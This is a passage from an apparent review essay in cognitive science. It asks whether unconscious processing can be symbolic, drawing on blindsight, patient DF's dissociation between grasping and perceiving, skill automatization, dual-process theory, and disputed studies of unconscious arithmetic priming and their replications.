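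Michel and Lau also propose that perception has its own threshold. Neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire when no elephant is present, but this doesn't give people faint experiences of elephants. If a patient's signal stays below this threshold, the patient who says no is reporting correctly. They concede that answers alone cannot distinguish a strict threshold for experiencing from a strict threshold for reporting, and this is why the dispute has lasted so long.

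One result seemed to settle the dispute. For stationary stimuli, GY was more sensitive in forced choice than in yes-or-no detection, even after the mathematical correction that makes the two comparable. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same difference in two monkeys with V1 damage on one side. Phillips answers that GY's threshold for saying yes may drift from trial to trial, which would make him look less sensitive only in the task that needs a threshold. Michel and Lau ask why it should drift for stationary stimuli and not for moving ones. They propose that GY is conscious of motion, which helps him keep his threshold steady.

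Both views are a problem for the idea that only conscious processing is symbolic. If Phillips is right, we can learn nothing about unconscious processing from blindsight, and GY's guesses draw on a conscious signal that varies in strength, which is evidence against Claim 3. If Michel and Lau are right, the signal is unconscious, but GY can use it for arbitrary tasks, such as pressing a key that the experimenters have assigned to "second interval". He could even name colours that he said he did not experience. This is hard to reconcile with Claim 1, unless a dedicated process does only the detecting and passes its result to a flexible system that chooses the response.

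Experimenters tested that flexibility by showing a patch of stripes in either the upper or the lower part of GY's blind field. At high contrast he picked the correct part 64 per cent of the time. When they told him to pick the part without the stripes, he still picked the part with them 62 per cent of the time. Perhaps the unseen signal pushes the response in one direction and an instruction cannot reverse it, as Claim 1 would predict. Phillips has a more ordinary explanation, that GY may have followed the rule "choose the stronger signal unless I see the stripes, and then choose the other one". Since he rarely counted anything as seeing, he would usually have picked the part with the stripes.

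### DF and the slot

Patient DF gives Claim 1 better support, because she can use the same unseen information to guide her hand in one task but cannot use it in another. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed her. Afterwards she could no longer recognise everyday objects or her husband by sight. She could still see colours and textures, but not shapes.

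Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and their colleagues reported in 1991 that DF could not say how a slot was tilted, or match its tilt with a card held in her hand. Yet when asked to post the card through the slot, she did it accurately. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* adds that in video recordings of a similar test, her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position, so she was not finding the angle by touch.

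DF showed the same contrast with flat wooden blocks that had the same area, colour and weight but different widths. She could not tell a square block from an oblong one, or show a block's width with her finger and thumb. But when she reached out to pick one up, her finger and thumb opened in proportion to its width before they touched it. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) compares such studies from two decades. Her estimates of width stayed at chance in these studies, while her grip adjusted to the blocks almost as well as other people's, with a small but consistent deficit.

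Goodale and Milner explained this in 1992 by proposing two visual streams. The ventral stream runs from the early visual areas along the underside of the brain to the temporal lobe and produces the perception of objects. The dorsal stream runs upwards to the parietal lobe and turns the position, size and tilt of an object into commands for the eyes, arm and hand. DF's worst damage is in the ventral stream of both hemispheres, in an area that other people use to recognise objects. Part of her dorsal stream is active when she grasps things in a brain scanner. By contrast, patients with optic ataxia, who have dorsal damage, can describe an object but reach for it clumsily.

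The information in the dorsal stream does not last. In one test, experimenters showed DF a block, took it away, and two seconds later asked her to show how she would have picked it up. Her grip was no longer related to the block's width, whereas other people can still match their grip to the block after 30 seconds. Her memory was not the problem, since she opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry. Goodale and Milner think that people who mime a grasp rely on a memory of what they saw, and DF had never seen the block's shape. The fading makes sense for a system that guides movement, since reaching for a cup depends on where it is now relative to the body, and that changes with every step.

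### Dedicated and graded

DF's case closely fits the definition of dedicated hardware. She uses the same finger and thumb to show a block's width as to pick the block up, and the same light reaches her eyes in both tasks. Her dorsal stream evidently has information about the width, because her grip depends on it. Yet she cannot give the width when the experimenters ask her to estimate it, so an instruction does not redirect the information from one task to the other.

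Eye movements suggest that jobs can be divided even more finely. *Perceptual restoration fails to recover unconscious processing for smooth eye movements*, a study of 11 people with V1 damage from strokes, found that their eyes jumped to targets in the blind field with fairly normal accuracy. Eyes normally begin to follow a moving target automatically after such a jump, but these patients' eyes did not. Training restored some of their conscious perception of motion but not the automatic following.

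Francis Crick and Christof Koch called systems of this kind "zombie" systems, meaning fast, specialised routines, rather like reflexes, that each turn one kind of sensory input into one kind of action without any experience of it. They thought a slower, conscious system handles situations for which no routine is ready. Healthy people depend on such routines all the time. Morsella and Poehlman (2013) point out in *The inevitable contrast* that nobody is conscious of working out which muscles to use, or of the small corrections the arm makes on its way to a moving object.

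The computation behind a grasp also looks graded. The widest opening of the hand during a reach rises in a straight line with the width of the object:

opening = a + b × width

If b were 0.8, for example, the hand would open 8 millimetres further for a block 10 millimetres wider, and 4 millimetres further for one 5 millimetres wider. The opening varies continuously with the block's width, rather than taking one value for "narrow" blocks and another for "wide" ones. DF's b is somewhat smaller than other people's when she grasps a block, and close to zero when she estimates its width. Her errors are like those of someone who estimates 27 + 45 from a feeling for the two numbers, rather than those of someone who adds them and forgets to carry the one.

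A straight line is not proof, because a computer program that works with digits could also produce one. But the brain's method seems to be graded. Morsella and Poehlman write that many neurons in the motor cortex together determine whether an arm moves left or right. Some of these neurons also fire for a movement that a distracting stimulus suggests, although the person is not aware of preparing it. So the brain can partly prepare two actions at once, to different degrees. None of this looks like an operation on discrete, reusable items, so these cases are consistent with Claim 2. But they cannot establish it, because reaching and grasping are the tasks in which symbols would be least useful.

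### Touch, other damage and illusions

Thomas Schenk suspected that DF was using touch. She felt the block at the end of each grasp, and might have used that to correct her poor vision on later trials. In 2012 he tested this by using a mirror to show DF a block where there was none. With nothing to touch, her grip no longer matched the width of the block she saw.

Whitwell and colleagues, who include the founders of the two-streams account, replied that reaching for a block that is not there is another kind of mime. In this situation, even healthy people's hands behave as they do when giving an estimate. The group repeated the experiment with a real block of constant width behind the mirror, while the block seen in the mirror varied in width. DF always touched something, but touch gave her no information about the width of the block she saw, and her grip still varied with that width. In another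 test, she picked up each block straight after estimating its width, and her estimates did not improve. These experiments answer Schenk's objection fairly well. They also show that the dorsal stream needs some touch at the end of a movement to keep working normally.

DF's damage also extends to the dorsal stream, which is a harder problem. Scans show lesions on both sides in part of that stream, and the surrounding tissue has shrunk over the years. Hesse and Schenk (2013) report in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery* that she reaches and grasps poorly when the target is off to one side of where she is looking. They conclude that she is not a mirror image of patients with optic ataxia, and consider the possibility that some movements require an intact ventral stream. Whitwell and colleagues blame the dorsal damage instead. Even with objects straight ahead, DF was slightly worse than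 20 healthy people at posting a card and at choosing where to hold smooth, pebble-like shapes, but the gap between her actions and her judgements was still far larger than theirs.

If the two streams also work separately in healthy people, a size illusion should distort their judgement of size but not their grip. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks larger among small discs than among large ones. Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale reported in 1995 that people's grip followed the disc's real size much more closely than their judgement did. Critics replied that the comparison was unfair because people judged two discs against each other, which combined two opposite illusions, but grasped only one disc at a time.

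Karl Kopiske and colleagues ran a larger test in 2016, with 144 people in four laboratories, and found that the illusion did affect grasping. Defenders had suggested that the fingers were steering round the neighbouring discs as if they were obstacles, but the results ruled this out. The processing that produces the illusion seems to influence the system that guides a healthy person's hand. Like the result from the listeners who heard "wheel", this counts against strict encapsulation more than against Claim 1.

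### What unseen information does not do

DF reaches for things of her own accord because she can see that something coloured is there. Only its shape is missing from her experience. *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* describes her trouble choosing which part of an object to grasp. She can grip a hammer well but in the wrong place, because choosing the handle requires knowing that the object is a hammer.

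In 1986, the psychologist Anthony Marcel wrote that a thirsty patient with blindsight would not try to take a glass of water in the blind field. Some defenders of the global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to information available throughout the brain, regard this lack of initiative as a sign that the processing is unconscious. In Block's terms, the information is not poised for the control of action, though an experimenter can extract it by asking the patient to guess.

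Phillips objects that nobody reaches for a glass they do not think is there, so a patient who experienced it faintly but had a strict threshold for judging it present would also sit still. He adds that much of what people consciously hear, such as distant traffic, prompts no action either. In one experiment, patients detected stimuli just as well without a cue for when to guess. He also counts TN's walk down the corridor as voluntary behaviour that nobody prompted step by step. Outside the laboratory, though, TN used a stick to find obstacles and needed another person to guide him, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception*.

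## Learning a skill: from deliberate steps to automatic performance

The processing that guided DF's hand was probably never conscious, even before her accident, but other skills begin consciously. Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin, in *Automatic and Control Processing and Attention*, point out that people learning to type or play tennis have to attend to every movement, are slow and make many mistakes. With practice they become faster and stop noticing the steps. If only conscious processing is symbolic, the format of the processing should change as a person practises the same task. Smolensky expected this change because he thought practised tasks pass to the intuitive processor.

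### Searching for letters

*Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977), which reports the classic experiments, distinguishes controlled processing, which demands attention and usually deals with items one at a time, from automatic processing, which needs little attention and deals with many items at once. People can set up or change a controlled process at will, but they find it hard to change or suppress an automatic one.

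Before each trial, a person memorised up to four characters. Twenty frames then flashed past, each containing up to four characters, and the person had to report any that belonged to the memorised set. With four characters in memory and two in each frame, comparing one pair at a time takes up to eight comparisons per frame.

Under consistent mapping, a character used as a target never appeared as a distractor. For example, a person might always look for digits among consonants. Under varied mapping, a letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. People did much worse under varied mapping when they had more characters to remember or look through. Under consistent mapping, the number of characters made almost no difference, and even the hardest consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) describes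 the same pattern in response times. At first, each extra item adds a constant amount of time, but with enough consistent practice the added time falls almost to zero.

Shiffrin and Schneider tracked this change by training four people to find consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. With frames of letters lasting 200 milliseconds, the trainees found just over half of the targets at first and about 90 per cent after 1,500 trials. They reported actively rehearsing the memorised letters for roughly the first 600 trials, then gradually stopped noticing any rehearsal. By trial 2,100 they were finding about 82 per cent of the targets in 120-millisecond frames. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that a controlled search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per frame to do as well.

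When the two sets of letters were swapped, so that the old targets became distractors, the trainees did worse than they had as complete beginners, even though they knew about the swap. They had originally needed about 900 trials to reach 90 per cent, and now they needed about 2,100. In another experiment, people with roughly 20,000 trials of practice switched between looking for digits and looking for consonants. They all predicted that this would make no difference, but their chance of spotting both targets when two appeared fell from about 80 per cent to about 20 per cent, and it barely recovered over nearly 1,600 more trials.

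Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that the practised characters had come to attract attention automatically, and after the swap they attracted it to the wrong places. This is good evidence for Claim 1, because a few thousand trials had produced a process that an instruction could not redirect. The trainees could do the new task only by returning to a slow, deliberate search.

The results are weaker evidence for Claim 2. A learned tendency to look towards a K involves no steps or general rule, but nobody would need a general rule to notice a K. A better test would start with a task that people clearly do by following a rule.

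### Counting through the alphabet

Logan used such a task, showing people equations such as A + 2 = C and asking whether they were true. To check E + 5 = K, a beginner counts F, G, H, I, J, compares J with K and answers "false". The letters are discrete, and the counting rule works for any letter and any number, so this is conscious symbol manipulation. It is also slow, typically taking about a second plus 400 to 500 milliseconds for each count, so adding 5 takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds longer than adding 2.

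Logan's trainees practised with ten letters and the numbers 2 to 5. Over 12 sessions they saw each of 80 equations 72 times. By the end, they took hardly any longer to add 5 than to add 2.

Their times roughly followed the power law of practice, which describes how people speed up at tasks ranging from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems:

T = a + bN^(−c)

In the formula T = a + bN^(−c), T is the time the task takes on the Nth attempt, a is the time that would remain after unlimited practice, b is the time that practice can remove, and c is the rate of learning. For true equations in which people added 2, Logan's best estimates were a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 milliseconds and c = 0.317. On the tenth encounter, 10^(−0.317) is about 0.482, so T is 384 + 2,052 × 0.482, or about 1,373 milliseconds.

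| Encounter with the equation | Predicted time (milliseconds) |
| --- | --- |
| 1st | 2,436 |
| 2nd | 2,031 |
| 10th | 1,373 |
| 36th | 1,043 |
| 72nd | 913 |

Each doubling of practice cuts the remaining removable time by about a fifth. The second encounter saves 405 milliseconds, while the 36 encounters after the 36th save only 130 milliseconds in total.

The law did not hold for equations in which people added 5. After about 24 encounters, they suddenly began to learn faster. Several said they had deliberately memorised these equations because they were the hardest. Logan did the same when he tried the task, remembering E + 5 = J by thinking of the psychologist E. J. Gibson.

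In *Bending the Power Law*, Rickard (1997) found that people practising an invented arithmetic operation switched from calculating the answers to remembering them. To work out 4 # 17, they subtracted 4 from 17, added 1 and then added 17, which gives 31. By about the 60th time they saw each problem, they remembered the answer. No single power curve fitted all their response times, but one curve fitted the trials on which they calculated and another fitted the trials on which they remembered. People may therefore seem to be getting steadily faster at one process when they are switching to another.

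### Compiled rules, stored answers and stronger connections

John Anderson's ACT-R, a theory of the mind that runs as a computer model, comes closest to the idea that conscious rules become unconscious ones. ACT-R has a memory for facts and a separate set of if-then rules called productions. Anderson holds that people can state the facts they know but not their productions. A beginner uses general productions to interpret instructions stored as facts. Practice then combines successive productions into one, which can also include a fact that the learner previously had to retrieve from memory.

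In column addition, for example, one production might retrieve the fact that 7 and 5 make 12, and another might write down the 2 and carry the 1. The compiled production would be "if the column contains 7 and 5, write 2 and carry 1". It skips the 12, so the person has no intermediate step to notice, but it still operates on discrete symbols. If such productions are general and people run them without awareness, Claim 2 is false.

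ACT-R also uses graded quantities to choose among its symbols, though the symbols themselves are discrete. *SAL* (Jilk, Lebiere, Anderson and colleagues, 2008) explains that every stored fact has an activation, a continuous quantity that determines how quickly and reliably the person can retrieve it. Another continuous quantity determines which production runs.

Logan doubted that compilation could explain alphabet arithmetic. If people were merging steps, they should have progressed to counting in twos and then in fours. Instead, they went from counting in ones to remembering the answers.

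In Logan's own theory, people get faster by remembering answers, while their counting speed stays the same. Each time they attend to an equation, they store a separate record of the occasion, and they retrieve these records when they see the equation again. The retrievals race against one another and against the counting, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. More records make a fast finish more likely, just as more dice make a low number more likely. One die averages 3.5, the lowest of two averages about 2.5, and the lowest of ten about 1.2. The lowest number also varies less with more dice. Logan showed mathematically that the average response time and the standard deviation of response times should both follow power laws with the same exponent c, and his data mostly fitted this prediction.

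If Logan is right, the conscious steps stop happening rather than becoming unconscious. He suggests that automatic performance seems unconscious because retrieval takes a single step, which leaves nothing in between to observe. The answer itself still comes to mind. A stored answer such as "A + 2 = C" consists of discrete items, but it doesn't help with K + 2, so it lacks the generality of a rule. Logan's theory is therefore compatible with Claim 2.

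Network accounts are compatible with it too. In a theory that Walter Schneider developed in the 1980s, each success moves the strength of the connection between a stimulus and a response a fixed proportion of the remaining distance to its maximum. If the maximum is 1 and the proportion is 20 per cent, the strength grows from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36 and then to about 0.49. Under varied mapping, the same stimulus requires different responses at different times, so the changes cancel out and people learn little. The network contains only graded connection strengths, not rules or records of particular occasions.

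### Evidence that could separate the explanations

One test is whether a skill transfers to new material. In a 13th session, people who had practised with one half of the alphabet switched to the other half, and their times again rose by about 400 milliseconds for each count. If practice had produced a faster general rule for counting, that rule should have worked for the new letters. But a compiled production in ACT-R can be as specific as a memory, for example "if the equation is A + 2, the answer is C". The result is therefore evidence against a general unconscious rule, but not against ACT-R as a whole.

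Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe another test, by Rabinowitz and Goldberg, in which people answered questions such as D + 3 = ?. Those who had practised only a few examples were also quick at answering them in reverse. Someone who remembers that D + 3 = G can start from any part of it, but a production that begins "if the equation is D + 3" doesn't help someone who starts from G. Anderson and colleagues accept that people remember specific examples and use them to answer faster.

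Logan tested whether practice leaves a separate record of each encounter or changes the strength of a single connection. People saw the same strings of letters many times. Some always judged whether a string was a word, while others alternated between this and judging whether they could pronounce it. The second group improved less on the word task but estimated how often they had seen each string just as well. If the two kinds of judgement had simply cancelled each other out in one connection, the second group would have lost that information. Logan admits that a mind with both connection strengths and separate records could produce the same results.

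Some practised skills do transfer. Schneider and Arthur Fisk trained people to look for members of a category, and 60 to 90 per cent of the benefit carried over to members they had not practised, which suggests that they had learned something more general than a list of answers. Logan replies that a person who decides that a trout is a fish may store the occasion as another encounter with "fish". He also accepts that people can learn general procedures and that Anderson's theory fits those cases better than his own.

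Alphabet arithmetic was therefore an easy test for Claim 2, because people saw the same 80 equations repeatedly and could memorise them. A harder test would keep changing the items, so that remembering old answers would not help. People do this kind of task whenever they understand a sentence they have never heard before.

### Do the features of automatic processing go together?

Shiffrin and Schneider's distinction belongs to a family of dual-process theories, which divide thinking into a fast, automatic, intuitive kind (Type 1 or System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (Type 2 or System 2). If only conscious thought is symbolic, the two kinds also differ in whether they use symbols. Ron Sun defends a version of this view in *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*. His computer model of the mind, Clarion, uses symbols for explicit processes and neural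 networks for implicit ones. Sun also warns that intuition can be slow and that people can sometimes control it.

In 2018, the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that the features on such lists do not cluster. Their best example is a puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. According to the forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, Melnikoff and Bargh point out that the wrong answer is uncontrollable, because no experiment has found a way to make people think of a different one first, but also intentional, because it occurs only to people trying to solve the puzzle.

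Logan had described similar mixtures of automatic and controlled behaviour in 1988. People are slower to name the colour of red ink when the ink spells "blue", which suggests that they read the word without meaning to. But the effect disappears if they are searching the word for a particular letter. Skilled typists, who hardly think about individual keys, can often stop typing within one keystroke of a signal to stop.

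*The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018) defended dual-process theory against Melnikoff and Bargh in the same year, replying that they were attacking an assumption that current theorists had already rejected. Evans and Stanovich (2013), for example, define the two types more narrowly. Type 2 thinking needs working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it, and Type 1 does not. This answers the objection, but under this definition speed or lack of effort is no longer enough to classify a process, let alone to tell whether it uses symbols.

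The dispute was still open in 2026. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback control*, report that brain imaging has not found distinct patterns of activity for the two types. They also cite evidence that people can sense a logical contradiction intuitively. *Emotion Beyond Bias* concludes that sensitivity to logic no longer distinguishes deliberate thinking from intuition. If these intuitions come from an unconscious rule of inference, they would count against Claim 2. But people have met many arguments of the same form, so they may be recognising a familiar pattern, as Logan's trainees did when they stopped counting.

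## Arithmetic on numbers that are not consciously seen

Logan's trainees could stop calculating and rely on memory. A more direct test is to present an arithmetic problem that people don't consciously see and check whether its answer still affects what they do next. Arithmetic has all three marks of symbol manipulation, so if the brain can work out 9 − 3 − 4 without the person consciously seeing the numbers, Claim 2 is false.

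The usual method is priming. Experimenters present a hidden number or calculation, called the prime, and then a visible number, called the target, to which people respond as fast as they can. If people respond faster to a visible 2 after a hidden 9 − 3 − 4 than after a hidden calculation with a different answer, the brain has apparently worked out the 2. Experimenters can hide the prime by masking, which means showing it for a few hundredths of a second between other patterns. They can also use continuous flash suppression, which shows the prime to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other, and can keep the prime invisible for several seconds.

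### How researchers decide that a number was unseen

Subjective measures rely on people's reports of what they saw. In *Studying unconscious processing*, a set of recommendations from 32 researchers, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) prefer a four-point scale from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" to a clear experience. A cautious person may deny a faint experience on such a scale, a weakness that Phillips pointed out in research on blindsight.

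An objective measure is a forced choice, such as whether the hidden digit was larger or smaller than 5, and people who do no better than chance count as unaware. Blindsight researchers took DB's and GY's good guesses as a sign of unconscious vision, but priming researchers would usually exclude people with the same scores for being aware of the stimulus. Stockart and colleagues think either interpretation could be right and no current method can settle which, so they recommend using both kinds of measure.

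The question also has to be about whatever feature of the prime is supposed to have the effect. If the question is too hard, a person who glimpsed part of the prime will fail it and count as unaware. People may also stop trying after a long run of guesses. And awareness tests tend to be short. In 12 studies that Stockart and colleagues cite, they averaged 82 trials, compared with 335 for the main task.

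### How excluding people can create an effect

Researchers can rarely hide a stimulus from every participant, so after the experiment they often exclude anyone who scored above chance on the awareness test. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, argued that this can make conscious effects look unconscious.

Suppose an awareness test has 64 questions with two possible answers each. Someone who guesses gets 32 right on average, and a score of 40 or more counts as better than chance. Suppose also that half of the participants see nothing, while the others see just enough to be right 60 per cent of the time. Those who see a little will average about 38, and roughly 61 per cent of them will score below 40 and stay in the experiment, as will nearly everyone who sees nothing. Almost four in ten of the people classified as unaware will therefore have seen something. If the hidden sum speeds up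 responses by 30 milliseconds in those who see a little and has no effect on anyone else, the group classified as unaware will show an average effect of about 12 milliseconds, which the researchers will report as unconscious.

This is regression to the mean, in which people chosen for a low score on an unreliable test tend to score higher if they take it again. Researchers disagree about how much it distorts results. *Regression to the mean does not explain away nonconscious process* (2021), by Asael Sklar, Ariel Goldstein and Ran Hassin, used simulations to argue that Shanks had overestimated it. A reply, *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, defended Shanks. Stockart's group, which includes Shanks, considers some misclassification unavoidable and asks researchers to show that it does not explain their results. Morey, in *The theologian and the black cat in a dark room*, suggests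 modelling how performance changes over the whole range of awareness, instead of looking only at people who seem to have none.

### Is the hidden number larger than five?

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues reported in *Imaging unconscious semantic priming* (1998). People pressed one key if a visible number was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. According to lecture slides from the Collège de France, a hidden number appeared for 43 milliseconds just before the visible one, between two strings of random letters. Every number was 1, 4, 6 or 9, written as a digit or a word. When asked directly about the hidden numbers, people did no better than chance. Yet they responded faster when the hidden and visible numbers were on the same side of 5. Brain recordings also picked up covert motor activity, as if the hidden number had made people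 start to prepare a response.

Critics, including the psychologist Markus Damian, suspected that the effect did not depend on the numbers' meaning. The same few numbers appeared repeatedly as visible targets. Someone who has pressed the right-hand key for a 9 dozens of times may have learned to connect its shape with that hand, so a hidden 9 could start the movement without the brain working out that 9 is more than 5. Shiffrin and Schneider's trainees learned this kind of connection with letters.

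Later experiments answered this objection, at least partly. In *Long-Term Semantic Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing*, Greenwald, Abrams and colleagues asked people whether two-digit numbers were larger or smaller than 55. Hidden numbers affected the responses even if they had never appeared among the visible ones, so people could not have learned to connect them with a response key. But the context of the task also produced some paradoxical effects. The brain seems to use both the number's meaning and what the person has recently been doing.

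This finding is hard to reconcile with Claim 1. People are not born with a circuit for pressing the right-hand key when a number is larger than 5. The participants did this because the experimenters told them to, and the hidden numbers were processed according to that instruction. The experimenters also changed the response instructions half-way through. A defender of Claim 1 can say, as with GY, that a dedicated process only recognises the number and a flexible system chooses the response. But the motor activity suggests that an unseen number reaches the flexible system. The process is also not fully automatic, since Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) found that the effect of the hidden number depended on whether people could predict when the visible one would appear.

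Claim 2 is safer. A digit is a symbol, but deciding whether it is more than 5 requires only a rough sense of its size, and the brain could make the comparison with a graded quantity, as DF's hand did with the width of a block. The priming results fit this. People say "seven" faster after a 6 than after a 5, so each number seems to activate nearby numbers, especially the closest ones. This would be surprising if the brain handled 6 and 7 only as separate symbols.

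### Two operations in a row

Symbol manipulation usually takes several steps, each using the result of the one before. Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene studied the shortest possible sequence, two steps, in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009). Participants had to add two to a digit, or subtract two from it, and then compare the result with 5.

For most digits, a person could skip the first step and still give the right answer. For example, 1 and 1 + 2 are both smaller than 5. Skipping the addition gives the wrong answer for 4, because 4 is smaller than 5 but 4 + 2 is larger. The same is true of 6 when people subtract two. Only these cases show whether people compared 5 with the result of the arithmetic or just with the digit on the screen.

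Sackur and Dehaene found that people could do each operation alone on a digit they did not see, but combined the two only when they saw the digit. This is the best experimental support for Claim 2, because the unconscious brain appears unable to pass an intermediate result from one step to the next. The result also agrees with global workspace theory, which Dehaene helped develop.

The experiments support Claim 3 less well. Even when people saw the digit, they began the comparison before they had finished the addition, and at first they compared the digit on the screen. Someone adding two to 4, for example, first compares 4 with 5. Sackur and Dehaene describe conscious chaining as slow, effortful and imperfect. A program that handled symbols one step at a time would finish the addition and then compare the result with 5.

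Consciously chaining mental operations may not need a separate symbol processor. In *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*, Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill modelled this kind of task with simulated neurons that communicate by discrete signals. They treat the problem as flexibly routing information between operations.

### Hidden equations

Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) reported in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* that the unconscious brain can chain arithmetic operations. They thought that earlier methods had not given unconscious processes enough time, so they used continuous flash suppression to hide equations such as 9 − 3 − 4 for 1.7 or 2 seconds. Half a second later, a visible number appeared and people read it aloud. This number was never one of the digits in the equation or a partial result such as 6, so repeating one of those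 numbers could not explain a faster response to the answer.

People read a number faster when it was the answer to a hidden subtraction. This result comes from 17 of the original 42 students, after the exclusion of 21 who scored above chance on the awareness test and 4 more who said they had seen something. In the test, students judged whether the first digit of the equation was odd or even, so someone who had glimpsed only the other digits could have passed as unaware.

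Sklar and colleagues tried to rule out awareness by fitting a line relating people's priming effects to their awareness scores. The line predicted that someone exactly at chance would still respond about 15 milliseconds faster. But the awareness scores were as unreliable as before, and a person who happened to score at chance might still have seen something.

In another experiment with 65 students, the equations stayed hidden for only 1 or 1.3 seconds. The 30 students left after exclusions also showed the effect for subtraction, but as a group they still scored above chance on the awareness test. However, students who scored higher on that test showed less priming, the opposite of what one would expect if awareness had caused it.

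Neither experiment found any effect for addition, although people who could see the equations solved additions faster than subtractions. In a pilot test, they took 2.2 seconds on average to subtract, including the time to respond. In the shortest condition of the second experiment, the visible number appeared 1.5 seconds after the hidden equation did. The unconscious brain would therefore have had to subtract about as fast as people do consciously, even though it failed at addition, which is easier.

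Sklar and colleagues did find an effect for addition when they changed the task. After a hidden sum such as 8 + 7, people judged whether a visible equation such as 9 + 6 = 15 was correct. They made mistakes on 3.2 per cent of trials when the two sums had the same answer and 4.4 per cent when they did not. Most adults know by heart that 8 + 7 = 15, so the participants could have remembered the answer instead of calculating it. This makes the result easier to believe, but it also means the result is not evidence against Claim 2.

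### Five reanalyses

The psychologists Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in five ways. They first repeated the original analysis and got the same numbers. Then they accounted for some visible numbers taking longer to say than others, whatever comes before them. For subtraction, the best statistical model still included a priming effect, but it was not much better than a model without one.

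They also analysed subtraction and addition together. Sklar and colleagues had found a significant effect for only one of the two operations, but this alone does not show that the operations differ. In the combined data, the best model included neither a priming effect nor a difference between the operations.

Numbers activate their neighbours, so if a hidden 9 − 3 − 4 had produced a 2 in people's minds, a visible 3 should have been easier to read than a visible 6. In another analysis, Moors and Hesselmann found no such pattern. An exact answer reached by rules might not activate its neighbours, but single digits do activate theirs, so the difference would need an explanation.

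Finally, they tried to tell from each response time whether the visible number had matched the hidden answer. One method was right 53.1 per cent of the time and another 50.9 per cent. Such low scores are consistent with a small effect as well as with no effect. If response times had a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, for example, a real effect of 15 milliseconds would allow only about 53 per cent correct guesses. The scores do show that a single response time provides little evidence that anyone solved the hidden problem.

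### The replication that changed its result

A team led by Andrew Karpinski repeated the experiment with 94 people and equations hidden for 1.3 seconds. The first version of their paper, *Unconscious arithmetic processing*, reported unconscious addition but no unconscious subtraction, the reverse of what Sklar and colleagues had found. Moors and Hesselmann also asked for these data and noticed a problem with the response times.

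Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* published a letter in which Karpinski explained the mistake. The team had removed unusually slow responses from the totals but still divided by the original number of responses. Suppose a person reads 20 numbers correctly, 19 of them in 500 milliseconds each and one so slowly that the team removes it. The remaining total is 9,500 milliseconds, which gives the correct average of 500 when divided by 19 but 475 when divided by 20. This error of 25 milliseconds is larger than the effect that Sklar and colleagues had estimated, and such errors appear only in conditions where someone was unusually slow.

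The correct averages showed no sign of unconscious addition or subtraction, and the team retracted the paper. Their revised version, *A direct replication* (Karpinski, Briggs and Yale, 2019), reported weak evidence of unconscious subtraction. The same replication has therefore supported unconscious addition, then neither operation, then unconscious subtraction. Results that change with the analysis are poor evidence for anything as surprising as unconscious calculation. Even so, FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the revised paper as a successful replication.

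*Doing arithmetic non-consciously* (Dogge, Gayet and Peelen, 2022) presents a registered plan for another replication. Registering a plan limits the exclusions and calculations researchers can choose after seeing the data, and the problems in both earlier studies arose from such choices.

### A hidden instruction to add

In 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller claimed that people can add hidden numbers even when the instruction to add is also hidden. A masked word, either "add" or "represent" in French, appeared before two masked digits such as 2 and 3. People then saw a character and said whether it was a number or a letter. They recognised a 5 faster after the hidden 2 and 3, but only if the hidden word was "add".

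If this is right, it refutes Claims 1 and 2. In the 1998 experiment, people knew what task they were doing, and only the number was hidden. In this experiment, the unconscious brain would have had to read the instruction, keep it in mind, switch tasks from one trial to the next and apply a rule to two digits. The result would also have had to last 1.2 seconds, until the visible character appeared, although most effects of unseen stimuli fade within a few hundred milliseconds.

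The evidence came from 32 people, with 14 trials in each condition. Ric and Muller tested awareness by asking people to name both hidden digits. A random guess would be right only 4 per cent of the time, and someone who saw one digit clearly would still usually fail. Ric and Muller did not test whether people had seen the word.

*No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules* (Tal and Mudrik, 2024) reported two attempts to repeat the experiment, with three times as many trials and a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. In the first attempt, Tal and Mudrik adjusted the contrast for each person so that the word and digits were as strong as possible while staying invisible, and people rated what they had seen after every trial. In separate tests, people chose between two words and between two pairs of digits, so seeing a single digit was enough to choose the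 right pair.

Tal and Mudrik tested 269 people to get the 126 they had planned for. Most of the excluded people either had too few usable trials or scored above chance on an awareness test. The remaining participants showed no sign of unconscious addition, and the data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Tal and Mudrik added some of their exclusion rules during data collection, but the result was the same with only the planned rule, which left 195 people. The exclusions are also less of a worry here because Shanks's concern was that they can create a false effect, and this study found no effect.

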